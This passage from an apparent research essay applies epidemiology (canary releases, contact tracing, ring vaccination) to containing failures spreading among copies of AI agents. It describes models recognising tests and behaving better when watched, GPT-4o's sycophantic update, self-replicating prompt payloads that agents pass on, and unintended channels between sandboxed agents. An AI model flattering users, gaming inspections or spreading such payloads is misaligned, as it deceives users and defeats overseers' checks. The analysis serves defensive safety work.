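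Susceptibility to one hazard is also a poor guide to susceptibility to another. The evidence that Rabinowitz and colleagues collected suggests that sheep might give early warning of an anthrax attack but not of one with Q fever, another bacterial disease. Similarly, a copy that the operator has made easier to persuade might be no more likely than any other to reveal a fault in an update. Retraining could even hide the fault by changing the part of the mind that contained it. And if the credulous copy can send messages, it can pass on what infects it as well as show it early, as a periwinkle does with disease.

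Weakening an emulated person's judgement so that she breaks down sooner would be much harder to defend than exposing her early to a risk that everyone will face anyway.

### Canary releases in software

Software engineers borrowed the name for a practice in which the canary is no more delicate than the other servers. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the practice as a partial and temporary deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The servers that receive the change are the canary, and the others are the control group. After the outage described earlier, CrowdStrike promised to release its rule updates in a similar way.

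In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If engineers send only 5% of the traffic to it as a canary, the overall failure rate is 1% (0.05 × 0.2), instead of the 20% that a full deployment would cause. This limits the damage but can also hide the fault, because many services have a 1% error rate for other reasons. Engineers therefore have to compare the canary's 20% failure rate directly with the control group's.

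The canary has to be large and busy enough, and run for long enough, to represent the full release. Google recommends running it for at least as long as one unit of work takes. That might be seconds for a web server, but the canary release of a copied mind that works on week-long projects should last at least a week. Comparing the same machines before and after a change is risky, since users may behave differently on Monday than they did on Sunday.

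Google also warns that canary and control can influence each other. A user who receives an odd answer from the canary may change their next request, which may go to the control group. Copies that exchange messages would have this problem constantly. If the updated copies passed a fault to the others, both groups would get worse together and the comparison might show no difference. An operator would have to keep the groups separate during the trial and also check both against a fixed standard.

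Google automates many of these comparisons. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It tested whether the canary was meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either was healthy. Such a test would miss any defect that every copy inherited from the original.

The system also learned what was normal for each service. If engineers kept retrying a change that it had rejected, it could eventually accept the dangerous behaviour as typical. Davidovič and Beyer expected this risk to shrink as engineers came to trust the system and investigated its rejections. Operators of copied minds could similarly teach their monitors to accept a decline spread over many releases.

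### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A canary release can run without technical faults and still fail because the operator measures the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

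OpenAI reported that the update had passed its automated evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluation and user-test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

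The trial met most of the conditions for a canary, because its users were ordinary users who got the new model before everyone else. But people tend to like flattery, at least for a while, so the model's flattery probably improved the figure that should have revealed the problem. A larger or longer trial with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident.

The expert testers did give a warning, but it was vague and there was no agreed way to weigh it in the decision. An operator could decide in advance how many such doubts should delay a release. This would cause some false alarms, since testers will sometimes find a good model odd because it is new.

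### A sentinel that knows its role

Carbon monoxide affects a canary whether or not the bird knows why it is in the mine, but a copied mind might work out that it is a sentinel and behave differently as a result.

Language models can already do part of this. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would rank the test higher about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that went with such suspicions, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Newer models are probably better at recognising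 tests, and a model may suspect one without mentioning it.

A copy may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, but if recognition makes a failed copy behave better, inspections will miss more failures. Suppose a failed copy recognises 80% of inspections and behaves well during those. In the earlier example of daily doubling, the expected number of failed copies at discovery would rise from about 700 to about 3,500.

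The risk that subjects will recognise a test is more serious when they are identical copies. An inspector who fools nine human employees out of ten still learns something from the nine. Copies with the same weights are likely to notice the same clue, so if one of them sees through a test, the operator may learn nothing about any of them, even though their unanimous good behaviour would look like very strong evidence.

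The simplest remedy is to give the copies no test to recognise. The operator can pick copies at random after they have finished their work and examine their records to learn how they behaved on real tasks. A canary release has the same advantage, since the updated copies are serving real users. Google also describes a method that duplicates real requests, sends them to the version under test, and discards its answers. This works well for single questions, but an agent that tries to book a flight needs a confirmation from the airline, and a fake one may reveal the test.

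These methods sacrifice some of the head start because any harm they reveal has already happened during real work. They would also raise a problem of consent if the copies were people. A person can agree to serve as a sentinel only if she knows about it, but knowing may make her behave unusually well. Medical trials deal with a similar conflict by telling all volunteers that some of them will get a placebo, but not which ones. An operator could tell every copy that it might be a sentinel on any given day and let each decide whether to accept those terms. Copies of one person would probably all give the same answer, so a refusal could leave the operator with no sentinels.

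## Can contact tracing and quarantine keep pace with software minds?

When a sentinel copy fails, the operator learns that something is wrong but not how far it has spread. Health workers in the same position begin contact tracing. They trace forward to find people the patient may have infected, and backward to find the person or place that infected the patient. They then isolate people who have the disease and quarantine their contacts, who may turn out to be healthy.

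*The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes tracing, which targets the contacts of known cases, as a middle course. Isolating only the known cases is cheap but misses undetected infections, while measures for the whole population would probably work but at a high cost. Tracing succeeded against smallpox and SARS but failed against foot-and-mouth disease in Britain.

### Infection before symptoms

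Isolation cannot prevent the infections that a patient causes before anyone knows the patient is ill. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) therefore describes an outbreak by its initial reproduction number, R, and by θ (theta), the share of transmission that comes from people who haven't developed symptoms yet or never will.

If health workers isolate a share ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, and isolated patients infect nobody, the reproduction number falls to

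R(1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and the expression simplifies to Rθ, the number of people an average patient infects while free of symptoms. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, so isolation alone can work only if θ is below 1/R.

| Disease | R | θ | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 (Hong Kong) | Below 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Isolation needs contact tracing as well |
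| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control even with both |

The amount of virus in SARS patients peaked 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them before they became very infectious. Influenza takes about two days to produce symptoms, and a large part of the transmission has happened by then. Slow spread doesn't help if a large share of transmission happens before symptoms. Fraser and colleagues estimate that this share is more than 80% for HIV, and that isolation and tracing would have done little to control the early pandemic.

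θ depends partly on the health service. Infections that occur between the first symptoms and isolation are just as unpreventable as earlier ones, so every delay raises it. The case definition matters too. Health workers who isolate smallpox patients at the first fever face a lower θ than those who wait for the rash.

### A copy population with an R of 2.5

For copies, θ is the share of transmission that happens before the operator isolates the failed copy. With an R of 2.5, perfect isolation works only if θ is below 0.4 (1/2.5). For example, if a failed copy stays infectious for ten hours and infects one other copy every four hours, the operator has to isolate it within four hours. If isolation takes six hours, θ is 0.6, each failed copy infects 1.5 others, and the outbreak grows.

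The limit on θ is lower if the operator misses some cases. An operator that isolates 90% of failed copies needs a θ below 0.33, and one that isolates 75% needs a θ below 0.2. At 60%, isolation can't stop the outbreak even if θ is zero, because the missed copies alone produce one new case for every old one (0.4 × 2.5).

Contact tracing could make up for slow isolation. In the example with a six-hour delay, each case infects 1.5 others before the operator isolates it. If tracers reached half of those copies before they infected anyone, R would fall to 0.75. This is optimistic, though, since a copy infected in the first hour would have had five hours to infect others.

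More detailed models suggest that an operator should aim well below the limit of 0.4. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of early work on COVID-19, describes one in which tracing and isolation stopped outbreaks with an R above 2.5 only if less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a later review, lists models with conflicting results. In one, tracing 90% of contacts within half a day and quarantining them with 90% effectiveness brought R below 1. Another assumed 90% tracing and isolation, an R of only 1.5, and 40% of transmission from people without symptoms. The simple formula predicts that such an outbreak would be easy to stop, but the model gave less than a 20% chance of control.

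An operator willing to accept more false alarms could lower θ by counting a copy as failed as soon as a harmful plan appears in its memory.

### What phone apps achieved

Isolating people with symptoms was not enough to control COVID-19, because many infections came from people without symptoms. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) estimated that each case infected an average of 2.0 other people (R), and that 62% of transmission did not come from direct contact with someone who had symptoms. Perfect isolation of people with symptoms would therefore still have left R at about 1.2. The average time from one infection to the next was five days, which gave contact tracers working by interview very little time. Ferretti and colleagues predicted that an app could bring R below 1 by alerting contacts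 instantly, if enough cases isolated and enough contacts quarantined.

England and Wales launched a contact-tracing app in September 2020, and about 28% of the population used it regularly. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (2021) estimates how many cases the app prevented by the end of the year. A model based on the app's notifications gave 284,000, and a comparison of neighbouring areas with different uptake gave 594,000. Kendall (2021), in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, notes that 1.9 million cases were recorded in the same period even with the app, so the wave could have been between 5% and 48% worse without it. The range is wide partly because the app's privacy protections left researchers with little data, and because areas with high uptake may have had fewer cases for other reasons.

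Low coverage was probably a large part of the reason. The app can record a contact only if both people use it, so if users and non-users mixed at random, 28% uptake would cover about 8% of contacts (0.28 × 0.28). The technology itself did better. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) measured a technical efficacy of 80% for Norway's first app, and estimated that manual tracers could not have identified at least 11% of the close contacts it found. An operator could log all its own copies by default, but coverage would again be incomplete if those copies also dealt with another company's agents.

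Only about 6% of the people notified by the English and Welsh app later developed symptoms and tested positive, roughly the same share as among contacts traced by hand, so most quarantined contacts were never confirmed as cases. In the simulations in *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*, stricter rules contained the epidemic better but sent many more people into unnecessary quarantine. The best compromise counted only contacts longer than 15–20 minutes and closer than 2–3 metres. For copies, the equivalent of a long, close contact might be reading a complete harmful plan rather than a fragment of one, since complete plans seemed to spread harm more readily in the experiments with inherited work.

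A later study, *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, calculates the cases averted by multiplying five factors:

- the number of notifications
- the share of notified people who are infected
- the share of their infectious period that remains before they would have found out some other way
- the reduction in their risky contacts
- the number of later infections that each prevented infection would have led to.

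Pausing a copy would make the fourth factor 100%, which no health service can achieve. The third could still be close to zero if a copy passed on a failure within a minute of receiving it.

### Tracing back to the source

Sadamu Kojaku and colleagues showed in 2021 that backward tracing can be far more effective than forward tracing when some cases infect many more people than others. Suppose 100 copies have failed, of which 90 infect nobody and 10 infect 25 copies each. Each failed copy infects 2.5 others on average, but forward tracing from a randomly chosen one finds nothing 90% of the time. Backward tracing from any newly infected copy must lead to one of the ten that spread the failure, and from there to 24 other infected copies. In the team's simulations, well-targeted tracing prevented a significant share of further infections even when health workers detected few cases.

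*Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a 2026 review by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, also recommends backward tracing to find superspreaders and the places where many people catch a disease. Among copies, such a place could be a shared file that thousands of them read. Removing the file would prevent more infections than isolating its readers one at a time. If many cases instead traced back to the same update, the operator would know to stop looking for contagion.

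### Faster than human tracers

Early in an outbreak, according to Fraser and colleagues, the number of cases doubles in roughly

0.693 × T/(R − 1)

where T is the generation time, the average time from one infection to the next. With an R of 2.5 and a generation time of five days, cases double about every 2.3 days, and a tracer who loses an hour has lost very little. If copies infected one another after ten minutes on average, cases would double every 4.6 minutes. In the same lost hour, one case would become about 8,000.

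Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can spread across the internet within minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of computers infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. The Code Red worm of 2001 had taken about 37 minutes to double. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet, at least 75,000 machines. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then hardly any vulnerable machines remained uninfected.

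In the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated in *Internet Quarantine* how fast a defence would have to be. They simulated a worm like Code Red among 360,000 vulnerable computers and tested two responses. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, much like isolating patients. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whichever computer sends it. To keep infections below 1% of the computers for a day, blacklisting had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection, while filtering could wait two hours. Against a worm 100 times as fast, even filtering had to start within about two minutes.

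Those figures assume that every computer takes part. When only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks. A worm ten times as fast as Code Red could still reach 18% of the computers through the remaining 0.3%, however quickly the providers reacted. Filtering by those 100 providers still worked much better than filtering by half of all customer networks, a group of more than 5,000. An operator of copies would likewise gain most by monitoring the few channels that carry most of the messages.

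These studies are more than 20 years old, and a population of copies under one operator would differ from the internet of 2003. The operator could control most of the channels. Failures would probably spread more slowly than Slammer did, because language-model agents need time to read and write, but they would be harder to filter. Slammer used a channel that little legitimate traffic needed, and blocking a busier one might have done more damage than the worm. A contagious belief travels in ordinary working messages, and agents reword it as they pass it on. A filter that had to recognise each new wording separately would be no better than blacklisting.

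Thompson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about disease in a recent review. When the generation time is short, contacts may have infected others before tracers find them, and digital tracing solves only part of the problem. Tracing can also fail because cases outnumber the staff available to interview them. Software could look up a copy's contacts immediately, but inspecting their memories could become the bottleneck.

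An operator could also slow the copies down. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact new machines, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much effect on most legitimate traffic. Growth would still be exponential, but if the same limit stretched the generation time among copies from 10 minutes to 100, one case would become about 2.5 in the lost hour instead of 8,000. If the operator imposed the limit only after an alarm, the copies could work at full speed the rest of the time.

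### The two records that tracing needs

To trace copies, an operator needs both the contact graph and the lineage. Suppose copy A fails at noon. The contact graph shows that at 11:20 it read a file written by copy B. The lineage shows that the operator forked B from copy C at 11:00, and C's memory shows that C had failed at 10:40. Every other fork of C made since 10:40 is now suspect, even if it has never exchanged a message. The operator could not have connected A to B without the contact graph, or traced the failure past B without the lineage.

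Both records need accurate times, but the operator may know only when a copy last passed an inspection, not when it failed. If that inspection was a day ago and the copy has messaged ten new copies an hour since then, the operator has 240 direct contacts to check.

Following every link further would soon implicate every copy. If a message's sender and every copy it reached each went on to reach ten new copies an hour, that message could in principle influence a population of one million within six hours (11^6 is about 1.8 million). Quarantining every copy downstream would mean stopping the whole population. Pursuing the contacts of contacts was also inefficient in the simulations of digital proximity tracing. The operator would therefore want to record the content of each message in the contact graph and follow only the links that might have carried the failure.

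Wu and colleagues distinguish links that could carry information from links that have carried it. Tracers want the second kind, but where the logs have gaps, tracers have to use the first and quarantine every copy that might have been in contact with a case.

Those gaps may be common. Wu and colleagues used 15 public code repositories to examine 14 deployments of agent evaluations, in which many agents work on separate tasks and the evaluators normally assume that the agents can't communicate. The transfer between two containers mentioned earlier was one of five tests in this audit. A similar transfer failed in another system, which placed each project on its own network. A third system disabled network access by default. Systems advertised as having separate containers may therefore give very different protection.

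The audit also found possible links that did not involve networks. In one group of browser tests, agents shared application accounts, so one run could leave information for another that began after it ended. In one scoring system, separate attempts at a task shared a workspace, and one could overwrite the other's results. A contact graph based only on official messages would show no connection between these runs, so investigators could mistake contagion for a shared defect.

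The audit does not show that agents often use such channels. Wu and colleagues inferred some of the links from the code without testing them, and in the container test they ran the transfer themselves, without a language model. They found that disabling the receiving container's network blocked the transfer while local work continued. Closing an unneeded channel is likely to take less effort than logging it.

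### Pausing, restoring and replaying

An operator can quarantine a copy almost immediately by pausing it, and doesn't need its cooperation. Human quarantine can end after a fixed period because anyone who caught the disease will probably have fallen ill by then. But a paused copy can't develop symptoms, so after a month it is in the same state as when it was paused. To find out whether it is safe to release, the operator has to inspect its memory or let it run in isolation from the other copies. If the failure takes six hours to appear, the isolated run has to last at least six hours.

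The operator could instead return the copy to a checkpoint saved before the exposure. The restored copy is as vulnerable as before, so the operator should first remove the harmful file from shared memory. The operator should also save the failed state before overwriting it, because that state may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

Returning exposed copies to earlier checkpoints erases the work they have done since. If the operator returns 1,000 copies to checkpoints five hours old, the population loses 5,000 hours of work. If 6% of those copies have caught the failure, the same share as among the people notified by the app, 4,700 of the lost hours came from healthy copies. A restored copy also forgets promises it made to colleagues who still remember them, and restoring it doesn't undo the emails it sent or the payments it made.

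Replay, which works like the clean restarts described earlier, might recover some of the work. RogueHandoff-20 includes a simple version. Its software replayed the first agent's completed lookups and checked that they returned the same results. It also kept a log in which each entry depended mathematically on the one before, so any later alteration would be detectable. Replaying a long negotiation would be harder, because the customer's recorded answers make sense only if the copy says roughly what it said the first time.

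Applying this to digital people is speculative, but the methods that work best for software look like the worst ones for them. A paused person might notice nothing, yet her friends and colleagues would carry on without her. Returning her to a checkpoint would erase everything she had experienced since, and testing a duplicate of her in isolation would create another person, who might then have to be deleted. Ordinary quarantine, in which she keeps running and remembering but cannot contact the others, is slower, but it may be the only one of these methods she could reasonably be asked to accept.

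## When does vaccinating a ring around each case work?

If health workers have a vaccine that acts quickly enough, they can make the people in a ring immune instead of quarantining them. Parts of this method are old. According to Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2024), in *Etymologia*, the English town of Leicester introduced prompt notification, isolation and quarantine of smallpox cases in 1877.

### Smallpox in eastern Nigeria

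The intensified campaign against smallpox that began in 1967 initially aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population. *Smallpox*, an account of the disease and its eradication, reports that this had worked in northern countries, which monitored the quality of the vaccine and told people to get revaccinated every three years. It did not work where smallpox was most common, partly because many of those countries had little refrigerated storage and few experienced managers.

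In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working as a missionary in eastern Nigeria, faced a smallpox outbreak without enough vaccine for everyone. Other missionaries told his team by radio which villages had cases. The team vaccinated in those villages first, then used markets and family ties to judge where the disease seemed likely to spread next and vaccinated there. The outbreak ended although the team had vaccinated far fewer than 80% of the region's people.

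D. A. Henderson, who led the worldwide campaign, adopted and promoted Foege's strategy, according to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*. The last natural case occurred in 1977. But ring vaccination did not eradicate smallpox on its own. *Smallpox Eradication*, a history of the African programme, also credits freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat and a two-pronged needle that used less vaccine and took minutes to learn to use. Mass campaigns had also made many people immune before ring vaccination began. In Guinea, each team vaccinated an average of 2,000 people a day for two years.

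### Why a ring needs fewer doses

If a share v of a population is immune and everyone mixes at random, each case infects only R(1 − v) others. The outbreak dies out when this falls below 1, which means that v has to exceed

1 − 1/R

*Estimating the medical capacity required to administer mass prophylaxis*, a Korean planning study, gives smallpox an R of 3.5 to 7, so between 71% and 86% of people would have to be immune to stop it spreading. The campaign's 80% target was enough only where R was below 5, and only if immune people were spread evenly. Suppose R is 5, and everyone in the towns is immune but only 60% of people in the villages are. If the two populations are equal in size, 80% of people are immune overall, but in villages that mix mainly with one another, each case would still infect about two others.

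The same threshold applies to a ring, but to a much smaller group. If health workers protect a share s of the people each case would otherwise infect, R falls to R(1 − s), so s has to exceed 1 − 1/R. If R is 5 in a country of ten million, a mass campaign needs to immunise eight million people. With 100 cases and a ring of 80 people around each, a ring campaign needs at most 8,000 doses. This simplified comparison assumes that health workers find every case and reach the ring in time.

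Several properties of smallpox made that possible, and copies share few of them.

| What helped | Smallpox | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Visible symptoms | Villagers could recognise the rash | A copy may carry a harmful plan without any outward sign |
| Slow spread | About two weeks from one case to the next | Perhaps minutes |
| No animal host | The virus had nowhere to survive outside people | Shared files and old checkpoints could start a new outbreak |
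| A vaccine that works after exposure | Vaccination within about three days usually prevented or weakened the disease | A warning might work immediately, even on a copy that is already infected |
| Lasting immunity | Protection lasted for years | Restoring a copy to an earlier checkpoint would remove it |

### The Ebola trial in Guinea

In *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues (2017) used rings to test a vaccine as well as to deliver it. When a laboratory in Guinea confirmed a case in 2015, a team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, typically about 80 people. The researchers then randomly assigned the whole ring to be vaccinated either immediately or 21 days later. *The ring vaccination trial*, which describes the design, explains that a placebo was unacceptable because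 it would have withheld an available, promising vaccine from people in danger.

The researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after a ring's assignment, because people might already have been infected and the vaccine takes time to work. They found no such cases among the 2,119 people vaccinated immediately and 16 among the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was therefore 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.9% to 100%.

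The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because people in one ring tend to infect one another. The 16 cases came from 7 of the 47 delayed rings and none of the 51 immediate rings. If the vaccine did nothing, the chance that all seven affected rings would be delayed ones is about 0.45%. The comparison was also between people who had accepted the vaccine and a group that included some who never did. Counting only people in the delayed rings who consented at the first visit leaves ten cases in four rings, and the chance that all the affected rings would be delayed ones rises to about 5%.

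The trial's monitoring board ended random assignment in July 2015 although the interim result had missed the preset statistical threshold. *Ebolavirus*, a review of the immunology, adds that medical teams were not equally present in both groups, which may have biased the result. An article in The Conversation, *News about the success of a new Ebola vaccine*, called it possible, though unlikely, that the vaccine gave no protection.

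Later experience makes that very hard to believe. More than 250,000 people were vaccinated in rings during a long outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and cases again fell sharply about ten days after vaccination, although this was not a randomised comparison (de Moerlooze, Allen and colleagues, 2026, *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure*). Some vaccinated people still caught Ebola, but in one treatment centre 25% of them died, compared with 63% of unvaccinated patients (*Effect of Recombinant Vesicular Stomatitis Virus–Zaire Ebola Virus Vaccination*).

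A ring's protection depends on the vaccine's efficacy, but also on how many people in the ring are vaccinated and how soon. Counting everyone in the randomised rings, including children and people who refused, immediate vaccination reduced cases by an estimated 64.6%. It made no visible difference in the first ten days, with 20 cases among eligible people in the immediate rings and 21 in the delayed ones. Teams had reached the immediate rings an average of 9.8 days after the first patient fell ill, too late to protect many direct contacts.

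The second layer of the ring makes up for this delay. A ring needs roughly one layer for each generation of the disease that can occur before the vaccine takes effect. In Guinea that took about 20 days, somewhat more than one generation of Ebola, so two layers were reasonable. If copies infect one another every ten minutes and protection takes an hour, the ring needs six layers. With ten new contacts per copy, the sixth layer alone would contain a million copies.

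### The outbreaks of 2025 and 2026

Ring vaccination had become a standard response by 2025. Health workers in the DRC used it against an outbreak of Zaire ebolavirus, the species the Guinea vaccine was made for. In Uganda, researchers began a ring trial of an experimental vaccine against the related Sudan virus four days after the country declared an outbreak.

The much larger outbreak that the DRC declared in May 2026 involves a third species, Bundibugyo virus, which has no licensed vaccine. According to allAfrica's *Can a Vaccine Built for One Ebola Virus Stop Another*, there were 4,402 confirmed cases by 9 August, and vaccination had played no part in controlling the outbreak. The World Health Organization's advisers first recommended using the Zaire vaccine, Ervebo, only in carefully designed research. They then recommended a randomised trial because animal studies suggested some protection,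 particularly against death (Donmez, 2026, *WHO experts recommend testing licensed Ebola vaccine against Bundibugyo virus in Congo*).

The Tumaini trial began vaccinating rings in the autumn. Doctors Without Borders' *MSF calls for broader access to ERVEBO vaccine during Ebola outbreak* argues for wider use of ERVEBO in the meantime, since it may help people who have been exposed. By early December, the DRC had counted 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths, and the trial had added a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus. The first results are due in January 2027 (allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*).

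Rings also become impractical when there are too many cases. Boston 25 News' *Congo begins Ebola vaccinations for health workers* reports that the DRC had 70,000 approved doses of Ervebo, of which 20,000 were for the trial. In August there were 75 to 100 new cases a day. If each case had a ring of 80 people and everyone accepted vaccination, 20,000 doses would last about three days.

### The dispute over smallpox planning

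In 1947 New York City responded to a handful of smallpox cases by vaccinating millions of people. *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited* (Sepkowitz, 2004) describes the campaign's shortages and pushing crowds as well as its success. The United States again had to choose how widely to vaccinate after 2001, when it began planning for a deliberate release of smallpox.

Edward Kaplan, David Craft and Lawrence Wein argued in 2002 for vaccinating everybody as soon as an attack was recognised. They modelled a city of ten million people in which attackers had infected 1,000. Over a wide range of assumptions, mass vaccination led to far fewer deaths than tracing and vaccinating contacts. It also did better than starting with contacts and switching to mass vaccination later. In the same year, Elizabeth Halloran and colleagues simulated a community of 2,000 people who met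 mostly at home, at school and in their neighbourhood, and found that vaccinating close contacts prevented more cases per dose than mass vaccination did.

Both teams found that prompt mass vaccination contained outbreaks better than targeted vaccination if nobody was immune beforehand, but Halloran and colleagues also found that targeted vaccination became more effective when older people still had some immunity from childhood.

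The models differ mainly in how people meet and how quickly tracers can work. In the model of Kaplan and colleagues, anyone can infect anyone, and contacts wait in a queue for a limited number of health workers. If 1,000 patients have 50 contacts each and tracers can handle 5,000 contacts a day, the tracers need ten days. By then, if each patient infects three others (an R of 3), there may be 3,000 new patients with 150,000 contacts. In a small community where most infections happen among people who know one another, the queue is short and the right people are easy to find.

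The vaccine's side effects matter too. The old smallpox vaccine killed roughly one in a million people who received it for the first time, so vaccinating a country of 300 million could cause a few hundred deaths. That would be few compared with the deaths in a large epidemic, but far more than vaccination could prevent if the attack never came or infected only three people.

An operator with a complete contact graph would have no queue for interviews. It could also vaccinate contacts without first inspecting their memories for infection, which may be the slowest part of tracing. But if the copies all talk to one another, the population is more like the city modeled by Kaplan and colleagues than the community modeled by Halloran and colleagues, and a ring would be unlikely to work.

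### What could serve as a vaccine for a copy?

The simplest candidate for a vaccine is a paragraph in an agent's standing instructions that warns about "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, this warning gave agents almost complete protection, even when the researchers tried to breed payloads that would get past it.

Many warned agents also cured the infected agent by talking to it, which a vaccinated person can't do for a patient. One infected agent deleted the planted protocol from its file of standing instructions, described how the protocol had deceived it, and named the agent that had caught it.

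Cures of this kind would let an operator send fewer warnings. Suppose that each infected agent meets four others and infects 55% of the unwarned ones, the rate for agents that had stored a payload in their own instructions. R is then 2.2, and 55% of the population would need the warning to stop the spread. If warned agents also cured half of the infected agents they met, an invented figure, about 39% would be enough.

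The warning may protect against less than these results suggest. It describes ideas that come with a request to pass them on, so it could easily fail to protect a copy that inherits a half-finished unsafe task, which includes no such request. It would probably do nothing about a trait acquired through training. Similarly, the Ervebo vaccine's value against Bundibugyo virus is uncertain, even though that virus is closely related to the one the vaccine targets.

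Suspicion can also reduce efficiency, and one of the rules that the cured agent wrote for itself was "Prefer skepticism over efficiency". In 2025, Peigné and colleagues tested two defenses in simulated teams where an attacker had corrupted one agent. The defenses were general safety instructions and vaccines, which were false memories of having handled malicious messages safely. Both reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make agents worse at working together. Peigné and colleagues called this a "multi-agent security tax", which *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) explains as a trade-off between robustness and collaboration. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists secure coordination at scale without this loss of efficiency as an open problem.

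A vaccine can also be contagious. *Cowpox* counters the infectious images described earlier with a "cure sample" that makes agents pass it on instead of the virus. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the cure eventually returns every infected agent to normal. The method doesn't need a contact graph, because the cure spreads through the same conversations as the infection.

That convenience carries a risk also seen with oral polio vaccine, which contains a weakened live virus. The virus can immunise people who never received a dose, but on rare occasions it regains the ability to paralyse. An operator that released a contagious cure could not easily recall it if it proved harmful. The approach may also fail with agents that resist infection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted self-replicating messages so strongly that Papadopoulos and colleagues could not make even harmless action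 payloads spread to it, and an agent like that might reject a cure that included a request to pass it on. An operator would do better to put the warning directly into each copy's instructions.

A warning is only advice, and a digital person could disagree with it. Implanting a false memory or altering her mind to make her harder to persuade would be far more serious and would require her consent. In Guinea, the rings helped even though about a third of eligible people in the immediate rings went unvaccinated, mostly because they had not consented. That might not hold for copies of one person, who could all refuse, just as they might all refuse to be sentinels.

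### When one patch can reach every copy

Foege used rings because he was short of vaccine. An operator can reproduce a warning or a software patch without running out, and may be able to deliver it to a million copies at once. If the patch is safe, works immediately and doesn't reduce performance, there is little reason to give it only to the copies around each case, because a ring could miss copies that need the patch.

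A universal patch is also the fastest way to give every copy the same fault, as the CrowdStrike update did to computers. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of disabling every copy that receives it. Patching a million copies then carries a 1% chance of losing them all, while patching 100 rings of 80 copies puts at most 8,000 at risk. But rings are more dangerous if they have a 5% chance of letting the contagious failure reach the whole population. When both outcomes would be equally disastrous, the operator should prefer rings only if the contagious failure is less likely to escape them than the patch is to be faulty.

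Rings also have an advantage when the patch merely slows copies down. If the patch reduces each copy's output by 2%, patching a million copies loses as much work as switching off 20,000 of them. Patching only 8,000 copies in rings loses as much as switching off 160, and the operator can remove the patch when the outbreak is over.

An operator could learn whether a patch works much faster than the researchers in Guinea did, by giving it to isolated copies and deliberately exposing them to the failure. If 55% of unpatched copies succumb, the chance that ten copies with a useless patch would all escape is about 1 in 3,000. If a patch still lets 5% of exposures through, the operator would need about 60 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The trials should vary in task and wording, because identical copies tend to fail together.

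Checking the patch for harm takes longer, because some faults appear late. The Guinea researchers followed everyone for 84 days after vaccination. An operator can't wait that long during an outbreak, so it may have to use a patch that it knows is effective before it knows whether the patch is safe. Patching only the ring limits the risk to the copies most likely to benefit.

The operator could then widen the ring in stages, as in a canary release. It could also randomise rings, as in Guinea, to separate the effect of the patch from that of the extra attention given to copies near a case. But if cases double every hour, a six-hour pause between stages lets the outbreak grow 64-fold wherever the ring has leaked. The operator should therefore decide beforehand how many cases outside the rings would make it abandon them and patch everybody.

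Even then, it need not give every copy the same patch. If each half of the population got a different patch, half of the copies would still be immune to a failure that got past one patch. By the threshold above, that is enough to stop an outbreak only if R is below 2, but one bad patch could no longer disable every copy.

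## Are cloned crops and culled herds a closer model than human epidemics?

Most of the methods described so far come from human medicine and benefit from differences among people, which a population of copies largely lacks. Some of these differences are genetic. For example, people who inherit a certain mutation in the CCR5 gene from both parents are highly resistant to most strains of HIV. People also differ in age, general health and earlier infections. Farmers often plant millions of nearly identical plants side by side, so crop epidemics may be a better guide to what would happen among copies.

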